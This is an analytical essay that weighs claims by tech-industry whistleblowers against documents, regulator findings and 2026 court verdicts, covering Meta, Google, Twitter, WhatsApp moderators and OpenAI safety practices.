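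The record confirms Haugen's claim that Facebook kept worrying findings to itself. In March 2021, Zuckerberg told Congress that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health. In May, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". The company had held both decks since 2019 and had not shared its research with the academics and lawmakers who asked for it. However, the design of the surveys contradicts Haugen's claim that the documents prove Instagram causes self-harm, and they leave open whether it does.

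### What Arturo Béjar and the 2026 trials added

During Haugen's testimony, a Facebook spokesman objected on Twitter that she had not worked on child safety or Instagram and had "no direct knowledge of the topic". That objection does not apply to Arturo Béjar, who worked on user safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned from 2019 to 2021 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He told a Senate committee in 2023 that Meta pushed harmful content to teenagers, and in 2026 he testified against the company in at least two trials.

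In February he told jurors in Santa Fe that by the time he returned to Meta, safety had become a secondary concern as the company competed with TikTok, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial*. He was comparing two periods he had spent inside the company, four years apart.

In August, Arturo Béjar testified in Oakland, where a group of states was suing Meta. He disputed a 2021 post in which Zuckerberg responded to Haugen by writing that it was "just not true" that the company put profit over safety. "Based on my experience at Meta, that is not an accurate statement," Béjar said, as quoted in NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). He added that he had seen several internal studies of risks to teenagers, and that the company nearly always chose growth over safety when the two conflicted.

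This supports Haugen's judgment claim, but it is still one former employee agreeing with another. However, The Next Web's *Meta's first witness told a jury the problem was Mark Zuckerberg's culture* points out that Meta's lawyers could question him this time, which they could not do in Congress. Under cross-examination in Oakland, he agreed that his colleagues were well qualified and that none of the safety problems he worked on had been solved. Meta wanted jurors to conclude that the problems were hard, not that the company had neglected them, and his answers fit either reading. In Santa Fe, the company challenged his evidence instead. *Meta assails former executive at New Mexico trial* (Hughes, 2026) reports that its lawyers asked why he had been "lingering" on "disgusting" videos while testing Instagram's safety features. That is a fair challenge to his test, because recommendation systems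 respond to what a user watches, but it does not bear on what he saw at work.

Béjar told the Oakland jury that Meta took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He has also said that Instagram's researchers had identified addiction as a potential problem before he returned in 2019, and that the company renamed it "problematic use." California Insider's *Meta knew about addiction issues and misled parents, whistleblowers testify in trial* quotes him as saying, "They changed the name of it, and you couldn't talk about it."

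The slide decks partly confirm Béjar's claim. One uses "problematic use" as a category, as did a Meta safety executive in a separate trial in Tennessee. She conceded that she could not "rule out" addiction, but said the evidence so far showed only "problematic use", according to Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*. The other deck contains the word "addiction". In notes from 2021, Facebook objected to it as a clinical term that the survey had not defined. At least one Instagram team was therefore still using the word in a presentation in October 2019, so the ban Béjar describes was not complete. The company did have a preferred term, but the claim that it chose the term to bury the subject rests on his memory of a conversation with one researcher.

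The Santa Fe verdict is the most useful one for checking these accounts. The jury saw internal correspondence, heard from executives and former employees, and considered whether specific statements by Zuckerberg and Mosseri had misled users, according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*. The Associated Press' *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reported that the jury found in March 2026 that Meta had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation and about effects on children's mental health. That finding, from people who heard both sides, supports Haugen's claim of concealment. The penalties and a later court order totaled $942 million, and Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, report that Meta plans to appeal.

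A Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, Huamani and Ortutay reported in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. The woman said she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed jurors documents in which Zuckerberg and other executives described efforts to attract and keep children and teenagers, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta has appealed. The verdict concerns one person's history and does not establish how Instagram affects teenagers in general.

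Other cases settled before a jury could decide them. A week after Béjar testified in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add safety measures to settle with 47 states, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026). The Tennessee case, in which internal documents were again central, also settled. No jury ruled on Béjar's Oakland testimony about children under 13, so that claim remains unresolved despite the size of the payment.

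### Misleading investors

Haugen also filed complaints with the SEC, alleging that Facebook misled its shareholders by making public statements that its own research contradicted. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, later made a similar charge against that company.

Her documents could prove only part of such a case. A plaintiff has to show that a statement to investors was false or misleading, and that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would have cared about it. The internal review of cross-check is good evidence that Facebook's public description of its rules was inaccurate, but it doesn't show that anyone would have paid less for the shares on learning that celebrities got an extra review. The New Mexico juries applied a consumer protection law, so their findings about what Meta told users don't settle what it owed shareholders, and the claim remains unresolved.

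### Sophie Zhang and fake political engagement

Sophie Zhang was a data scientist at Facebook for nearly three years. When the company fired her in the fall of 2020, she posted a 7,800-word memo to its internal forum on her last day. Such farewell posts are common there, though rarely so long (Ortutay, 2021, *Facebook whistleblower*). Zhang began by telling colleagues that she was officially "being fired today for poor performance" (Wong, 2021, *How Facebook let fake engagement distort global politics*). Her readers could look up much of what she described, so it was risky to make things up.

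Zhang worked on inauthentic activity, which is different from false information. In a later *Presentation to California State Senate Judiciary Committee*, Zhang gave the example of 10,000 fake accounts posting that cats are adorable. The message is harmless, but the accounts give a false impression of how many people are posting it. In Honduras, she wrote, thousands of inauthentic assets had boosted the president, Juan Orlando Hernández. In Azerbaijan, such assets harassed the opposition, posting about a million comments a month. The people running the Azerbaijani accounts started at nine each morning, stopped for lunch and took national holidays off, which suggested they were paid staff.

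Her main claim about Facebook's practices was that the company was slow to act. The conservative blog Hot Air relayed BuzzFeed's summary of the memo in *Former Facebook employee claims she was left alone* (2020), reporting that Facebook took nine months to act in Honduras and a year to begin looking into Azerbaijan. Facebook's own announcements supply the end dates. In July 2019, it said it had removed a Honduran network linked to people who managed social media for the government. In October 2020, a few weeks after BuzzFeed reported on the memo, it announced the Azerbaijani removals and linked that network to the ruling party's youth wing.

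The start dates come from Zhang. According to her presentation, the Azerbaijani operation was discovered and reported in August 2019, when the teams for Eastern Europe and the Middle East each said it was not their responsibility. Facebook announced the removal fourteen months later. In its public responses, the company disputed her view of its priorities but not her dates. Guy Rosen, its head of integrity, said that she was describing fake likes and that the company prioritized more harmful threats.

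Zhang's claim that Facebook knew about government-linked manipulation and left it up for months is confirmed. In his answer, Rosen effectively conceded much of what she alleged, because a company that ranks threats will leave some in place. The manipulation included harassing comments from the Azerbaijani accounts as well as fake likes. Zhang said the Honduran operators returned within two weeks of the removals.

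The reason for Facebook's slowness is a matter of judgment. *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (Global Voices, 2021) reports that the Guardian looked at cases in 25 countries and concluded that the company gave priority to those that drew international press or involved the United States and its adversaries. The order in which Facebook handled cases is consistent with that explanation, but also with the team being too small for its workload, and Facebook chose the team's size.

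### Jack Poulson and Dragonfly

In August 2018, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a research scientist who had spent two years in Google's AI division, resigned that month. According to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Acknowledgments*, he was protesting Google "rolling back its international human rights protections". He had worked on recommendation systems and language processing, not on Dragonfly, so his knowledge of the project was partly secondhand.

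His resignation letter mostly gave his judgment of the plan, which he called a forfeiture of Google's values, and his prediction that other governments would use it to demand the same treatment. He was more specific in a September letter to a Senate committee, where he described a blacklist that included the phrase "human rights" and a prototype that would let a Chinese partner company look up a user's searches by phone number. He also said that Google's internal privacy review of the project had failed badly.

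The Intercept, citing its own sources, had already reported the blacklist and the link to phone numbers, so Poulson's letter is not fully independent support for either. Google's executives confirmed the outline. In October 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that internal tests had shown the company could answer "well over 99 percent" of queries in China, which implies that it had identified the queries it could not answer. He told Congress in December that more than 100 people had worked on the project at one point, and that Google had no plans to launch it. In July 2019 another executive, Karan Bhatia, told senators that Google had ended the project.

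Poulson's claim that Google was developing censored search for China is confirmed. Leaks support his claim about phone numbers, but Google has not confirmed it. His claim about the privacy review is partly confirmed. In November 2018, Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer who had helped review the project, told The Intercept that its managers had kept the privacy and security team out of important meetings, but Google disputed his account. Poulson's forecast about other governments can't be tested because Google never launched the product.

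### Zach Vorhies and the charge of political manipulation

Zach Vorhies, a software engineer who left Google in 2019, gave about 950 pages of internal documents to Project Veritas, a conservative activist group. He said they showed that Google was reshaping what people saw to influence politics. The documents were real, and included a list of websites that Google kept out of a news feed on phones, a list of search terms that got special handling on YouTube, and training material on what the company called machine learning fairness.

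The training material is the best evidence for Vorhies's reading. It discusses an image search for chief executives that returns mostly men, and it raises the possibility of changing such results even if they match reality. An employee could reasonably conclude that Google was willing to adjust what people saw for social ends, but that doesn't establish a plan to swing an election. The website list shows that Google blocked certain sites from one product, but not whether the reason was spam, hoaxes, politics or something else. Supporting Vorhies's conclusion would take further evidence, such as an instruction to favor one party or search results that actually favored one.

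Others have tested Google's search results for political bias. The Economist searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018 and built a statistical model to predict how often each news site should appear, given its output, audience and reputation for accuracy. Right-leaning sites did not appear less often than the model predicted. Danaë Metaxa and colleagues at Stanford collected daily results for every candidate for federal office in the six months before the 2018 elections and found no bias along party lines. Ronald Robertson and colleagues recorded the searches of 187 volunteers and found that Google's ranking placed slightly more right-leaning sites nearer the top of the page than an unranked list would have.

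One researcher, the psychologist Robert Epstein, disagrees. He reported that search results shown to a panel of volunteers before the 2016 election favored Hillary Clinton. Even if his measurements were right, the lean could come from what publishers wrote that year or what users tended to click, without anyone at Google intending it. The Economist's method is meant to account for this by comparing each site with a prediction, though critics can object to the prediction too. If the people who judge accuracy lean one way, a model that rewards a reputation for accuracy will predict a gap between left and right, and the comparison won't count that gap as bias.

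The audits cover particular searches in particular years, so they can't rule out manipulation in others, and they don't measure motive. The files confirm Vorhies's claim that Google kept lists of blocked sites and terms. They contain no support for his claim that Google deliberately manipulated search for political ends, and the larger audits of the 2018 election season found no sign of the effect such manipulation should have produced.

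## Content moderation: accounts tested by inquiries, regulators and courts

Readers could check Frances Haugen's claims against the documents she took, but most people leave a company without copies of its files. When a former employee relies only on memory, someone else has to find the records. Companies, agencies and judges have done some of that checking for accounts of how platforms choose content, protect user data and treat moderators, but they were often answering a different question from the one the former employee had raised.

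### Facebook's Trending Topics

In 2016 Facebook showed users a list of popular news topics, called Trending, beside their main feed. Contractors reviewed the topics and wrote a short description of each. On May 9, Gizmodo published allegations from anonymous former contractors. One, whom Gizmodo described as having conservative leanings, said workers "routinely suppressed" stories about subjects such as Mitt Romney and the Conservative Political Action Conference, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Release of Facebook 'trending news' guidelines raises new questions*. The same person acknowledged that some colleagues had simply not recognized a topic, and other former contractors told Gizmodo they had not consciously suppressed conservative news.

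Facebook, which had said that an algorithm found the stories and that people only "lightly curated" them, denied the report. CBS News' *New details on how Facebook editors shape "trending" list* recounts that three days later, after the Guardian had obtained a copy, Facebook posted its 28 pages of guidelines for reviewers. Reviewers compared topics with the coverage of ten news outlets, including the BBC, Fox News and the New York Times, and could give a topic more weight if most of the ten were covering it. The Monitor had earlier asked Facebook about reports that it relied on particular outlets, and a spokesperson replied, "I don't know where that's coming from."

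The guidelines also let reviewers "inject" and "blacklist" topics. Osofsky, a Facebook vice president, gave harmless explanations for both in *Information About Trending Topics*. He wrote that injecting meant replacing a poor label with a better one, such as "#Odile" for a hurricane that the algorithm had listed under "Baja" and "Cabo". He wrote that blacklisting removed noise such as "DVD" and "#weekend", and that reviewers rejected about 40% of the topics in their queue. But the Guardian's copy of the guidelines gave the team a broader power than relabeling, because it allowed them to inject a newsworthy topic that was "attracting a lot of attention, such as #BlackLivesMatter". The Monitor could not find that example in the version Facebook released. Facebook soon renamed the two tools "topic correction" and "revisit".

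The contractors' claim that people shaped the list is therefore confirmed, but their claim about politics is harder to check. Fisher (2016), in *Facebook Trending Topics are Curated by Editors, Not an Algorithm*, found no instruction in the leaked guidelines to promote or suppress a political view. But written rules can't show what reviewers did on their shifts, which is what the former contractor had described.

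#### What Facebook's own inquiry could find

On May 10 John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Facebook for an explanation. The company's general counsel replied two weeks later in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016). According to the letter, investigators spoke to current reviewers, their supervisors and a cross-section of former reviewers, and analyzed data on reviewers' decisions. They found "no evidence of systematic political bias" and could not substantiate any specific allegation of suppression. eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016) reports that the data covered 3,000 decisions and that reviewers had approved liberal and conservative topics at "virtually identical" rates.

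A company that investigates itself chooses the questions, witnesses and records, and has a reason to prefer one answer. Facebook did not publish the 3,000 decisions or explain in its public summary how it had classified topics as liberal or conservative. Current reviewers also had good reason not to admit violating the guidelines, because Osofsky had just announced that doing so was a firing offense.

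An average can also hide one person's bias. Suppose one reviewer in a team of twenty approved conservative topics 20 percentage points less often than liberal ones, while the other nineteen treated both alike. If all twenty handled the same number of topics, the team's gap would be one point. Even if the 3,000 decisions were split evenly between liberal and conservative topics, chance alone would commonly produce a gap of one or two points, so nobody could detect the biased reviewer from the total. Stretch also wrote that most of the subjects named in the press had trended more than once, but they could still have been left out on the shifts the former contractor remembered.

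The most useful parts of Facebook's answer are its concessions. It conceded that it could not rule out a reviewer acting from "an improper motive". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* also quotes it as saying that until July 2015 its guidance had in some instances "prevented or delayed acceptance of topics that were not covered by major news organizations". Former contractors had similarly told Gizmodo that a story popular on conservative sites had to wait until larger outlets covered it. The rule was neutral as written, but it would have held back more conservative stories if more of them began outside the major outlets.

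Thune said that Facebook's recognition of these limits "lends credibility to its findings", and he concluded that the system had relied on human judgment more than the company had acknowledged. His conclusion carries some weight because he had no political reason to go easy on Facebook. But his committee was assessing the company's own answers, so it adds little independent evidence about what reviewers did. Microsoft was also investigating itself in the second review of its work for the Israeli military, but that review is more convincing because its result hurt the company by undermining its earlier assurance.

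Facebook changed the product anyway, dropping the list of ten outlets and a longer list of news feeds that had supplemented the algorithm, and retraining reviewers. In August it stopped having people write descriptions, saying in *Search FYI* that summarizing topics by hand would keep Trending from reaching more people. It also laid off the editorial team. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* put the team at 15 to 18 people, while Lichterman (2016) reported 26 contract editors and curators. Lichterman also reported that the automated version ran into trouble within hours.

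It remains unresolved whether workers routinely suppressed conservative news. None of these changes was an admission, and Facebook's figures are evidence against a large bias across the whole team.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker, ran security at Twitter from November 2020 until the company fired him in January 2022. That July he sent a complaint to the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. The Washington Post and CNN published it in August, and he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in September. He attached some internal material, but many of his claims depended on what he said he had learned as an executive.

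Twitter said it had fired him for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". Its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, told staff that the account was "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies". Agrawal did not specify in that message which claims were wrong, and each claim needs to be assessed separately.

#### Security and deleted data

Zatko said that about half of Twitter's employees had access to its live systems and user data, and that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software. The first claim fits a long official record. In 2010, the FTC alleged that Twitter had given almost all its employees administrative control of the service, which helped hackers break in twice in 2009. Twitter settled, and the resulting 2011 order required it to run a proper security program. In July 2020, before Zatko arrived, hackers phoned employees, obtained their credentials and took over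 the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. New York's financial regulator investigated and found Twitter's protections inadequate.

In January 2023, The Washington Post reported that another former engineer had told the FTC about an internal tool, once called "GodMode", that let engineers post from any account. The regulators' findings and the engineer's account support Zatko's claim of excessive access, but not his estimate that half the staff had it. The claim about servers is unresolved because no regulator has published an inventory of them.

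Twitter also paid a $150 million penalty in May 2022 to settle government allegations that it had used phone numbers and email addresses, collected for security, to target advertising. Because the case was about ad targeting and was settled before Zatko filed his complaint, it does not confirm his account.

He also alleged that Twitter did not reliably delete the data of people who closed their accounts, and that it had misled the FTC about this. Twitter told CNN that it had procedures to "begin a deletion process" but did not say whether it usually completed that process. The claim is unresolved, although if Twitter routinely completed deletions, it could easily have said so.

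In November 2023 a federal magistrate judge refused to release the company, by then called X, from the FTC's order or to excuse its new owner, Elon Musk, from testifying. The ruling let the FTC's investigation continue but did not decide whether what Zatko had said was true.

#### Foreign agents

Zatko alleged in his complaint that the Indian government had forced Twitter to hire at least one of its agents, who would have had access to a great deal of user data. He also told the senators that shortly before his dismissal he had learned of a suspected Chinese agent on the payroll.

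A criminal case shows that this kind of infiltration had already happened. In August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia in 2014 and 2015. Prosecutors said that a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, had looked up data on thousands of accounts for the Saudis before leaving the country. The verdict met the criminal standard of proof and makes Zatko's general warning credible, but it concerns earlier conduct and does not resolve his specific claims about India and China.

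#### Spam accounts

The complaint appeared while Musk was trying to abandon his agreement to buy Twitter because, he said, the company had understated how many accounts were fake. Zatko's claim was narrower, though many readers took him to be supporting Musk. Twitter reported that spam made up less than 5% of its "monetizable daily active users", a count of people who could be shown advertising. Zatko explained that Twitter already tried to keep spam accounts out of that count, so the 5% covered only those it had missed. He said executives had little incentive to measure spam across the whole service, and accused them of misleading the public about how hard they tried.

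None of this shows that the 5% figure was false, and Musk's analysts did not produce strong evidence against it either. Twitter's lawyer told the Delaware court that one firm had estimated 5.3% and another 11%, and said that neither figure came close to supporting Musk's public statements.

In September 2022 the judge, applying a lenient test for amending claims, let Musk add Zatko's allegations to his case. Musk bought the company in October, before a trial could examine the allegations. Zatko's description of how Twitter counted is consistent with the company's filings. His charge that executives misled people about spam is partly a judgment about their motives, and it remains unresolved.

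### The moderators' lawsuits

Unlike Zatko, who had been an executive, the people who review violent and sexual posts usually work for contractors on low pay. They can describe their own shifts in detail. In their lawsuits, they make claims about working conditions and also a medical claim that the work injured them.

#### Selena Scola in California

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts for about nine months through a staffing firm, Pro Unlimited. In September 2018 she sued both companies in a California court, saying that constant exposure to images of rape, murder and suicide had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. She alleged that Facebook had ignored safety standards it had helped write for this work.

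In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle the case for $52 million. By then it covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators in four states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, with more for those who had a diagnosis. Facebook also promised better access to counseling, and tools that muted videos and showed them in black and white. It admitted no wrongdoing. A judge reviewing such a settlement considers whether it is fair to the workers it covers, so the court never decided whether Facebook had caused Scola's illness.

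The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual recognizes the kind of injury she described. It generally excludes distressing images seen on a screen as a cause of PTSD, but makes an exception for people who see them repeatedly as part of their work. At least one contractor, Accenture, acknowledged the danger in a form it asked YouTube moderators in Texas to sign. The form, which reporters obtained in early 2020, warned that the job could lead to PTSD.

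It is less certain how common such injuries are. Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University surveyed 213 moderators and found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of them. Those who saw disturbing content more often reported more distress. One would expect this pattern if the work does harm, but a survey taken at a single point in time can't show how the moderators felt before they started.

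In January 2024 a court in Barcelona agreed with a man who had moderated Facebook and Instagram posts for a contractor that his work had caused his mental illness, and ruled it a work injury rather than an ordinary illness. The ruling does not establish what happened to Scola, but together with the medical evidence it confirms that moderating can cause serious psychological injury.

#### Daniel Motaung in Kenya

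Daniel Motaung moved from South Africa to Nairobi in 2019 to moderate Facebook posts for Sama, an outsourcing company. Sama dismissed him that year after he helped organize workers demanding better pay and conditions. In 2022 he described his experience to TIME magazine and then sued Sama and Meta. He alleged that the companies had recruited people with misleading job descriptions, given them inadequate psychological care and broken up their attempt to unionize.

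Part of this is confirmed. TIME reported, based on payslips, other internal documents and interviews, that some moderators took home as little as $1.50 an hour. Sama raised their pay soon afterward. The reason for Motaung's dismissal is disputed. Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues, but an employer might describe either real intimidation or ordinary labor organizing that way, and only testimony from those colleagues could show which it was.

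Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no power over a foreign company that did not employ Motaung. The labor court rejected that argument in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal did the same in September 2024. Both decisions were victories for Motaung, as press reports said, but the judges decided only that he could bring his case against Meta in Kenya.

More than 180 other moderators brought a separate case in 2023, after Sama stopped moderating for Facebook and laid them off. A judge ordered the companies to provide them with psychiatric care while the case continued. Such temporary orders protect claimants in case they turn out to be right, so this one did not settle the cause of their illness either.

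The moderators later filed medical reports on 144 of their group. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had diagnosed PTSD in all 144 and, according to the Guardian, considered most of the cases severe. A senior doctor's examination is much better evidence than a worker's own description. But everyone he examined was suing, he diagnosed them after they had lost their jobs, and he had no comparison group of Kenyans in other work. The reports strongly support the claim that these moderators were ill. They are weaker evidence of how much of the illness came from the posts they moderated, and they cannot show what share of all moderators are similarly ill.

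### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

The claims in Attaullah Baig's 2025 lawsuit resemble Zatko's. Baig joined WhatsApp in 2021 and, according to Bloomberg Government, says he soon found that about 1,500 engineers had "unrestricted access to user data" and that account takeovers were affecting 100,000 users a day. In January 2024 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that Meta's central security team had falsified reports to hide its decision not to fix some of the risks. He also says the company blocked features his team had built to protect users.

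Meta called Baig's allegations "distorted claims" and told SecurityWeek that several senior engineers had independently found his work below expectations (*Ex-WhatsApp Employee Sues Meta Over Vulnerabilities, Retaliation*). Baig says the bad reviews were part of Meta's retaliation, so it matters whether the engineers reached that view before or after he began to complain, which outsiders cannot tell without the reviews.

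Meta and Baig also disagree about his job. Meta says he was a level 1 software engineering manager with several directors above him, and was never head of security. Baig's lawyer gave reporters emails in which Meta employees called him head of security. Both could be accurate, since a company can give someone an impressive working title and a modest rank. His rank may still have limited what he could see of decisions made higher up.

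Documents that Meta gave SecurityWeek indicate that the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, found no retaliation and did not accept that Baig's complaints qualified for protection under the act. Baig says in his lawsuit that more than 180 days had passed without a final decision. Both can be true because an employee who objects to OSHA's findings can have a Labor Department judge hear the case afresh, and can go to federal court if the department takes too long. OSHA considered why Meta fired Baig, so its finding is provisional evidence against his retaliation claim, but the agency did not audit WhatsApp's security.

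The federal court dismissed his suit in March 2026 because it did not meet a legal threshold. Kim (2026) explains in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now* that one reason Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler gave was that his reports about cybersecurity did not concern internal accounting controls. A company could leave user data unprotected without affecting those controls. Beeler also found that he had not alleged facts amounting to securities fraud or wire fraud, Bloomberg Law reported.

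Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint, which Meta has asked the court to dismiss permanently, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. The company argues that he repeats theories the court has already rejected and still does not show that the managers responsible for the alleged retaliation knew of his protected reports. If Meta wins on the second point, Baig will have failed to connect his dismissal to his warnings, but the warnings could still be true.

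The separate suit by WhatsApp users has not tested them either. When Judge Rita Lin refused to sanction the plaintiffs, she noted that someone could in theory read messages without breaking the encryption, for example on a device before encryption or after decryption, the National Law Review reported. She did not find that anyone had done this. Baig's claim also differs because it concerns "user data," which can include contact details and profile photos that message encryption does not protect.

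A 2020 FTC order requires Meta to restrict employees' access to user data and to have an independent assessor examine its privacy program. In 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses, which Meta disputed. The reported gaps make Baig's account more plausible, but they don't confirm that 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access. Access logs from the period could establish how many did, and the draft and final versions of the security reports could show whether anyone falsified them. Baig's claims about WhatsApp's security will remain unresolved until an agency or court obtains those records.

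## AI labs: claims about specific practices, checked by admissions and sworn testimony

Several former OpenAI insiders have testified under oath in a lawsuit against the company. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, sued in 2024, accusing chief executive Sam Altman and others of abandoning the company's charitable mission to enrich themselves. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. Over three weeks, jurors heard from former executives, former directors and a former safety employee, some of them on video, about events that departing insiders had already described in public.

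Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility. They chose their questions for that purpose, so the trial examined some of the public allegations closely and barely addressed others.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times about a test that Microsoft, a major investor in the company, had run in India in 2022. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had put an unreleased version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine. The two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release, had not yet approved that version.

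Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied the story, telling the Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published while the denial still stood, called the charges "thin" and pointed out that the claim about the India tests was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the Times article.

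Part of the story had been public for more than a year. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in early 2023 that Microsoft had been testing its Bing chatbot in public since November 2022. Fortune (2023) described a user in India whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed" months before Microsoft announced it. These reports establish that a test took place, but not which model Microsoft used or whether the safety board had approved it, which are the details Kokotajlo added.

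Microsoft reversed its denial within about two months. Warren and Trahan (2024), two members of Congress, referred to "Microsoft's admission" in a letter to Altman dated August 8, 2024. They cited the Times report of June 4 for both the denial and the reversal, so the Times had probably updated its article to include the change. Madhyamam places the reversal after the New Yorker published a long investigation of Altman in April 2026, which is at least 20 months too late.

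The two descriptions of the admission also differ. Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed using GPT-4, while Warren and Trahan wrote that it had admitted using the model before the safety board approved it. Sworn testimony now supports the broader version. In May 2026 Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until late 2024, told the jury that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model itself did not present a huge risk, but the companies needed to get used to following their own safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

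Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness, but when OpenAI's lawyers questioned her, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. Because this concession hurt Musk's side, it makes the rest of her testimony easier to believe.

The evidence confirms that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India before the safety board approved it. Microsoft's admission is the best evidence because the company had first said the opposite. The other accounts are less independent than they look. Warren and Trahan relied on the Times. Jacob Hilton, a researcher who told the New Yorker that the incident was "kind of completely ignored", had been Kokotajlo's colleague and signed the same open letter in June 2024. Campbell worked at the same company and may have learned of the test from the same people.

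Warren and Trahan listed the test among signs that OpenAI's leaders had put profits before safety. This claim is weaker, because Microsoft ran the test and, according to Madhyamam, OpenAI had advised against it.

Altman may still have failed to tell his board. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes the New Yorker's account, in which Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning the test. As one of them, Tasha McCauley, left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. But Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the company having advised against it. It is unclear whether Altman withheld the information on purpose, because no one has established what he knew at that meeting.

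### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. This research needs the same scarce chips as OpenAI's products. OpenAI said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute [computing power] we've secured to date" to the effort.

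Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". In the passages that CNN (2024) quoted, he did not mention the 20% or accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. Altman replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do", but did not confirm that the team had been short of compute.

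The accusation about the pledge came from other people four days later, when *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI set computing budgets each quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. The sources said that Superalignment's regular budget was far below the promised share and that managers routinely rejected its flex requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

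Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company. That fits Leike's "past few months". Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. If so, the shortage can't have begun as a punishment for Sutskever's vote.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported the size of the shortfall in The New Yorker. In the passage thezvi quotes, four people who worked on or closely with the team said it had received between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. According to the article, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable work.

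Kahn's six sources and the New Yorker's four may overlap, since the team had only about 25 members. Leike talked to the New Yorker by name and could also have been one of Kahn's sources. The others stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested equity, so readers cannot tell how many different people the two reports relied on.

#### What the pledge committed OpenAI to

The announcement gave OpenAI four years but set no schedule. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% a year, or something like 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. A team that received 1% or 2% was far behind on a schedule of even 5% a year but on track on the slowest one. Leike bears some responsibility for this vagueness, since he and Sutskever are listed as the announcement's authors.

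The reported percentages also use a different base from the pledge. OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, while the New Yorker's sources estimated a share of the company's total compute, which may have grown since. If the total had doubled, 2% of it would equal 4% of the July 2023 amount. For 2% to equal the promised 20%, the total would have needed to grow tenfold in the ten months before OpenAI disbanded the team, so growth is unlikely to explain the gap.

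OpenAI has a better argument about who was supposed to receive the compute. In its announcement, the company dedicated the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and said it expected "many teams to contribute". Read literally, that wording did not entitle the Superalignment team to all of it.

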